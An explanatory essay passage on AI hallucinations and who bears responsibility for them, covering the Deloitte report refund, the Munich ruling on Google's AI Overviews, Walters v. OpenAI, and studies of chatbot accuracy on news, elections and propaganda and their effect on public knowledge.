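In 2025 the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report. A department had commissioned the report to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its staff had used a GPT-4o model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

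Neither the firm nor its client caught the errors before publication. Rudge caught them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that some of the cited works existed. The unchanged recommendations are only partly reassuring, since a client who pays for evidence expects the conclusions to depend on it. The refund didn't stop similar mistakes elsewhere. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes hallucinations in a report by another of the largest consulting firms.

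Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in government reports than in science, because no equivalent of a citation database exists for claims in policy papers. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

False statements about a real person or company can harm them even if they never used the chatbot. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled on such a case against Google. For some searches, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, as So (2026) explains in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

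German courts had long protected search engines from direct liability for what other people's websites say. The Munich court gave three reasons why this protection did not apply, according to PPC Land:

- **Google's own words.** The summary did not just display other people's text. The ruling, quoted in *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews* (2026), noted that the AI rewrote the results "in its own words and according to its own structure". One summary opened by confirming that the company was known for dubious practices and went on to list warning signs.
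- **No source for the claim.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the suspicious companies, so Google could not say that it was passing on someone else's accusation.
- **No other remedy.** If the law treated the summary like a search result, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the claim.

Google replied that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court rejected this argument, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The same reasoning would make a general warning label a weak defence. Readers can learn from a label that some summaries contain mistakes, but not that a particular accusation is false. Someone who reads that a publisher runs scams may buy from a competitor without the publisher ever knowing. The publisher never agreed to that risk, unlike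 a person who chooses to use a chatbot.

The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award compensation. According to Security Management, it also held that the summaries had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that the summaries were Google's own statements, since companies can have free-speech rights too. On 12 June Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*), and it described the errors as "specific and narrow". The ruling was not yet final, and it came from a regional court in interim proceedings, so other courts may not follow it.

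### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

A year earlier, a state court in Georgia had ruled the other way in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

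In May 2025 the judge decided the case for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about its limits, he had the real documents, and he soon established that the claim was untrue.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the claim was false or ignored clear signs that it was. As a public figure, he had to meet that higher standard. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and told users about them.
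- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. Riehl never published the claim.

The warnings were only part of the reason OpenAI won. The Munich summaries appeared to anyone who made the relevant searches, while only one sceptical journalist received the answer about Walters. Walters also wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault, whereas German law lets a victim demand an end to a false statement without proving that anyone was careless. The two rulings therefore don't contradict each other. A US plaintiff who had lost customers because of a widely shown summary would have a much stronger case than Walters did.

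### Who should answer for an error

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of the organisation that deploys it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he points out that a company would be liable for errors in summaries written by people. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

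There is also a practical argument for making developers responsible. A developer can add a citation lookup once and protect millions of users, who would otherwise each have to check citations themselves. But a developer that made its assistant more cautious could lose customers unless the law put the same pressure on its competitors.

The case for holding professionals responsible is that they are paid for their judgement and know what the output is for, whereas the developer usually can't know whether a user wants a court filing or an exercise for a law class. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, whether the draft came from a chatbot or a junior colleague. Looking up ten citations is a small burden compared with the damage a false one can do, and lawyers would have less reason to look if they could blame the software.

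This argument is convincing for lawyers and consultants, but it doesn't cover people who represent themselves, who account for about 59% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. They are responsible for what they file, but many can't check it as a lawyer could. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, want courts to explain the risk in their guidance and provide free access to legal opinions. They also want developers to build citation checks into free chatbots, or have weaker models decline legal work.

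In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, in a case that could test how far a developer's responsibility extends. Nippon claims that ChatGPT led a former employee to file a baseless case against Nippon after she had settled a disability claim. Pierga (2026) discusses the suit in *GPT, Esquire*. Nippon would have to show that the chatbot caused its costs, which is harder than showing that it gave bad advice, because the woman already had doubts about her settlement. A broad ruling against OpenAI could also lead developers to block all legal questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

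The fairest rule would put responsibility on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. Lawyers should answer to the court for the cases they cite, because they can read them first. Google should answer to a publisher for its summaries, since the publisher can't inspect every one that Google shows to strangers. When a free chatbot invents a citation, it would have been easier for the developer than for the user to check that the source exists. That is a good reason to require the check, even if the user remains responsible for the filing. Defamation law would not impose that requirement, because an invented case usually damages nobody's reputation, but the duty of truth that Wachter and colleagues propose could.

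## What false answers do to news, elections and public knowledge

A false citation in a court filing leaves a record that the other side can check. A false answer about an election date or a news event usually reaches one person in private. Some critics of AI companies argue that many such answers together could damage democracy, because citizens need some facts in common when they deliberate and vote. Their argument has four premises:

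1. Many citizens get facts about public affairs from chatbots and AI search summaries.
2. The answers contain errors that readers can't see.
3. Nobody corrects the errors later, or not in time.
4. As a result, people believe more falsehoods about public affairs, or they stop trusting any source.

In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, lists hallucination among several threats to truth. He considers these threats political problems because they weaken the knowledge that democracy depends on. He adds that this matters most under theories of democracy that expect citizens to reason together about policy, since they need a lot of reliable information to do so. Voters can manage with little knowledge if elections are only a peaceful way to replace governments.

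Public broadcasters worry more about distrust. Jean Philip De Tender of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which he thinks can deter them from taking part in democracy. His statement is quoted in The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

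### How many people ask AI about public affairs

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents worldwide used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Use was higher among people extremely interested in news (19%) than among those not very interested (7%).

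Some voters also use chatbots to learn about elections. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. When asked where they had got political information in the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television. Lepper (2026) reports a British poll in which one in five voters had used an AI service to find out about the 2026 local and devolved elections. The questions differ too much to measure growth precisely, but use has probably risen.

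Search summaries have a much wider audience because they appear without anyone asking for them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans say they read these summaries.

Much political use of chatbots has little to do with candidates. In the conversations analysed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people also asked about taxes, courts and state services, and 89.5% of their political messages sought information or help with writing and documents. Errors may therefore affect how people deal with public offices more often than how they vote.

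The first premise is true of search summaries and of the growing minority of people who use chatbots. But hardly anyone relies on chatbots alone, so most users may come across the right information elsewhere.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The largest test of AI assistants' news answers is the BBC/EBU study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, which means adding judgements that the source doesn't contain.

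| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline figure of 45% was the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, though many readers must have thought it meant that nearly half the answers were false. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate was similar for all four assistants, at 18% to 22%. Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall figures considerably. Without Gemini, 34% of answers would have had a significant issue and 18% a sourcing issue.

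These categories don't show exactly how many answers contained hallucinations. Some of the sourcing problems were claims that the cited page didn't support, which are hallucinations in the sense used here. Others were answers that gave no source and may have been true. The accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information. When asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

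Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with it, or about 5% of all answers. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity made up a statement by the city council and altered one by the head of a trade union, and presented both under the heading "Key Quotes".

The assistants also declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. Gemini told a Finnish broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months there instead of the planned eight days.

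The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI companies for audiences and want more control over how these companies use their work. Their journalists also decided which issues were significant. Many questions were about disputed or fast-moving stories, where assistants did worst. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The prompts asked assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material, which may have caused some sourcing errors that ordinary users wouldn't see.

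The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this drop could be due to chance because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The EBU (2025) wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have appeared by December 2026. The figures are therefore for systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

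### Google's search summaries

At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that the Munich court treated as Google's own statements, on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to the resulting article, reprinted as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

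According to the article, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate comes from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's searches, more than 5 trillion a year, which assumes that every search produces a summary and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Google objected that the test contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both points are fair, but Google handles so many searches that even a much lower error rate would produce many false answers. If only a tenth of searches produced a summary and 1% of those were wrong, Google would still give more than half a million wrong answers an hour.

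Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the summaries. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how software divided each summary into separate claims and compared them with the passages that Google had cited. Of 1,609 summaries from February:

- 39% gave the right answer, and the cited passages supported every claim;
- 52% gave the right answer but contained at least one unsupported claim;
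- 9% gave a wrong answer.

An unsupported claim may still be true, because Google's model may have used another part of the page or a page it didn't cite. But a reader who checked the cited passage would have found nothing there to confirm the claim.

Press reports also said that unsupported answers had risen from 37% to 56%. That comparison is based on only 158 questions that Oumi could test in both months. Wrong answers to the same questions fell from 11% to 6%, so the summaries became more accurate but harder to check.

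Nobody has shown that people would have done better without Google's AI summaries. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't test whether ordinary search results would have led users to better answers.

### Questions about how to vote

Errors about voting could do more direct harm, because someone given the wrong registration deadline may lose their vote. In an early test in January 2024, experts recruited for AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) rated half of the answers from leading models inaccurate.

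Several groups tested newer systems in the year before the US midterms of November 2026. States United put routine voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries (*AI and Elections*, 2026). De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models about voting in ten states. Forum AI tested four chatbots on a wide range of news topics, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Testers for the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories, its vice president Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). In Britain, the think tank Demos tested five services before the Scottish election in May, as described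 in Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*.

| Tester | Date | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | 7% (Google), 8% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | January–February 2026 | 0% |
| Demos | March 2026 | 34% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 36% of election answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 12%, including outdated answers |
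| Brennan Center | Published August 2026 | About 33% |

The results vary so much mainly because the tests differ. Demos included Replika, a chatbot built for companionship, and asked about three particular constituencies. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* reports that only 8.75% of answers were entirely wrong and 25.3% were partly accurate, but some of the errors were serious, including a wrong election date, an invented candidate and an invented expenses scandal. Forum AI reported that 90% of election answers failed, but it counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures.

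The 0% error rate is less impressive than it looks. On about 2 February 2026, Google began replacing its summaries of election topics with lists of links, which can't contain factual errors about elections because they make no claims about them. ChatGPT kept writing answers in prose, so its perfect score is more impressive, although the questions were routine and covered only three states. But it left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

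de la Fuente and colleagues provide the most useful detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice put election day on 4 November, a day late. In addition to the 12% of answers that were outdated or wrong, 16% omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong. These rates are probably higher than the national average because the researchers favoured states with recent rule changes or legal disputes. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces rather than the apps that voters use.

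As a rough estimate, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 voters ask a chatbot how to vote and 12 of them get a misleading answer. If between half and two-thirds of those 12 believe it, as in the medical experiments described earlier, 6 to 8 voters in 1,000 would be misinformed. Some would see the correct rule elsewhere in time. The rest could affect a very close race, but only if the errors fell more heavily on one side's supporters. The higher error rate in Spanish shows that errors needn't fall evenly.

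These tests support the premise that AI answers about public affairs contain errors, and the earlier experiments on reliance show that readers miss many of them. But the error rate depends heavily on the product and the question, and the best systems of mid-2026 answered most voting questions well.

### Mistakes and propaganda

Hallucinations are accidental, whereas propagandists want people to believe a particular falsehood, and the two problems need different remedies. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating contest in which he had beaten other technology journalists. A day later, Google ranked him first among such journalists and cited the contest. Training the system to stick to its sources would not have helped, because it had repeated its source accurately. It needed a way to assess whether the source was reliable.

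NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims already in circulation. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If they had got the newly answered questions wrong as often as the others, the 18% would have risen only to about 26%. The rest of the increase must have other causes, perhaps harder questions or unreliable pages found through web search.

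Tests in 2026 were more encouraging. NewsGuard's researchers and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did surprisingly well, though some search summaries need more caution. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions containing false claims about elections, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. In the Brennan Center's test, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated pressure.

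Those same chatbots made factual errors in about a third of their answers to the Brennan Center. They could correctly deny that voting machines were rigged but get a detail wrong or cite a page that didn't exist. Norden fears such mistakes could undermine the rebuttal, because a suspicious reader who finds one has a reason to dismiss the rest.

Unintentional errors by chatbots can also help propagandists. Researchers at the Brennan Center used AI tools to make fake images of election fraud, then asked chatbots whether the images were real. The chatbots often replied that the images were real, and sometimes credited them to real photographers or linked them to real events.

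Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They addressed three fears about generative AI:

- **More misinformation.** There is already far more than anyone could read. What limits its influence is demand, since a small group of people who seek it out see most of it.
- **More convincing misinformation.** People who want to deceive could already make good fakes with ordinary software, and often don't need to, because a false caption on a real photograph is enough.
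- **Personalised misinformation.** Tailored political messages have small effects, and they still have to reach people who pay little attention to politics.

This is a strong argument about propaganda, but its central point about demand doesn't apply to hallucination. Someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline has no reason to prefer a false date. Critics of the alarm can instead argue that accidental errors, unlike propaganda, don't push many people towards the same belief. Scattered mistakes about dates and names mostly don't favour anyone. This argument is weaker if most people use the same few models and those models share an error.

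### Whether anyone corrects the errors

When a newspaper makes a mistake, its rivals or readers may notice it first, and the paper can print a correction. A chatbot's answer appears in one conversation, where no editor or fact-checker sees it. Even if the company later fixes the fault, the person who read the false answer will probably never find out.

People who get a false answer can still learn the truth elsewhere. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI summary, there were no credible reports of his death, but just below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death. Anyone who read in a ChatGPT answer that Francis was still pope would also soon have learned otherwise from the news.

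Errors about local and obscure facts are seldom corrected this way. A voter who receives the wrong rule for returning a postal ballot may discover the mistake only when officials reject the ballot, or never. Models are also most likely to make errors about subjects with little documentation, so the errors that last longest may be among the most common.

Links to sources offer limited help. Judging by Reuters Institute figures, nearly half of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources, but the clicks recorded in the experiments on reliance suggest that they do so less often than they say. A familiar outlet's name may be enough to make people trust an answer about news. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, told CJR that participants in a study reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

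Over the longer term, AI answers could also weaken the organisations that correct errors. According to BBC/EBU, the Financial Times reported a 25% to 30% fall in visits from search. If news organisations lose readers and income to AI summaries, even accurate ones, they will have fewer reporters to find out what is true.

The third premise is therefore weak for major news, where the truth is hard to avoid, and much stronger for local rules and little-known people. There is hardly any direct evidence on how long people keep believing a chatbot's false answer.

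### What people learn from chatbots

One can test the effect on knowledge by giving some people a chatbot and others a search engine, then comparing their beliefs. Luettgau and his co-authors, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did so with 1,147 people:

1. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale of agreement.
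2. Each participant researched two of the four topics, using either an ordinary search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model).
3. They rated the statements again.

Participants came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. Doing research had an estimated effect of 0.26 in the statistical model's units, and the estimated effect was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective, but they clearly did not make people worse informed. Chatbot users also finished about 10% sooner.

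In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to agree with the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated".

Other experiments had similar results. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, found in two nationally representative US samples that people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered detailed questions better than those who had an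 ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident.

In a 2024 study in Science, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

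A system that can respond to the particular evidence each conspiracy believer cites could benefit public knowledge, since many people had thought that facts could not change such believers' minds. But the researchers had instructed the model to persuade people of something true. A persuasive model with false information could do harm in the same way, and the AI Security Institute warns that models are becoming more persuasive.

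These findings don't conflict with the broadcasters' results, because a person who reads twenty true claims and one false one can still end up better informed overall. The topics also differed. Climate change, vaccines and famous conspiracy theories are well documented, so models should make relatively few errors about them. The broadcasters asked about current events, on which the models' information was often out of date. No comparable trial has shown whether people learn as much from a chatbot about yesterday's news or their county's voting rules.

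The trials are the best available evidence on the final premise, and they count against the claim that chatbots have made people worse informed about major public issues. But the trials were short, and participants were asked to do research. Someone who glances at a search summary may learn and check less.

### Who gets the blame

The second half of the premise is that people lose trust in every source. News organisations have particular reason to worry about this, because an assistant can attribute statements to them that they never made. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France programme as if it were serious reporting, and a listener could reasonably have blamed the station.

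BBC/Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) draws on a survey of 2,000 British adults and discussions with 36 people. When asked who was at fault for an error in an AI news summary, 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% the company that provided it, and 13% the news organisation named in the summary. Over a third agreed, when answering quickly, that the news source should be held responsible. According to BBC/EBU, 42% said they would trust the original source less if a summary contained errors.

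In the discussions, people tended to blame the tool for a wrong date, but they put more of the blame on the named outlet when an error changed the meaning of a story, for instance by misreporting key figures. One woman asked what the BBC was "doing involved in this" and felt less inclined to believe the listed sources.

This is reasonable evidence that an assistant's errors can hurt an outlet's reputation, but not that they have done so on a large scale. Survey respondents were predicting their own reactions, and their attention was drawn to errors they might otherwise have missed. People in the discussions also expected to be more careful in future, but some went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names. The BBC commissioned the research and has an interest in the result. A stronger test would follow the same readers over several months and measure whether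 those who had seen errors trusted or used the outlet less.

In a field experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) showed some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. These readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but visited its website more often. They seem to have concluded that a reliable source had become more valuable. However, they already followed a serious newspaper, and the experiment concerned fake images rather than an assistant's mistakes.

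*Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's review of the evidence on AI and elections, argues that alarmist warnings about AI could themselves lower people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. A broadcaster worried about distrust could add to it by publicising a figure of 45% without explaining that the figure includes missing links.

There is little evidence so far that people are coming to trust nothing. Damage to particular outlets is more plausible, because readers can turn to a newspaper they trust only if they can tell its reporting apart from an AI assistant's version of it. That is difficult when the assistant attributes an invented quotation to the newspaper and adds a working link to its website.
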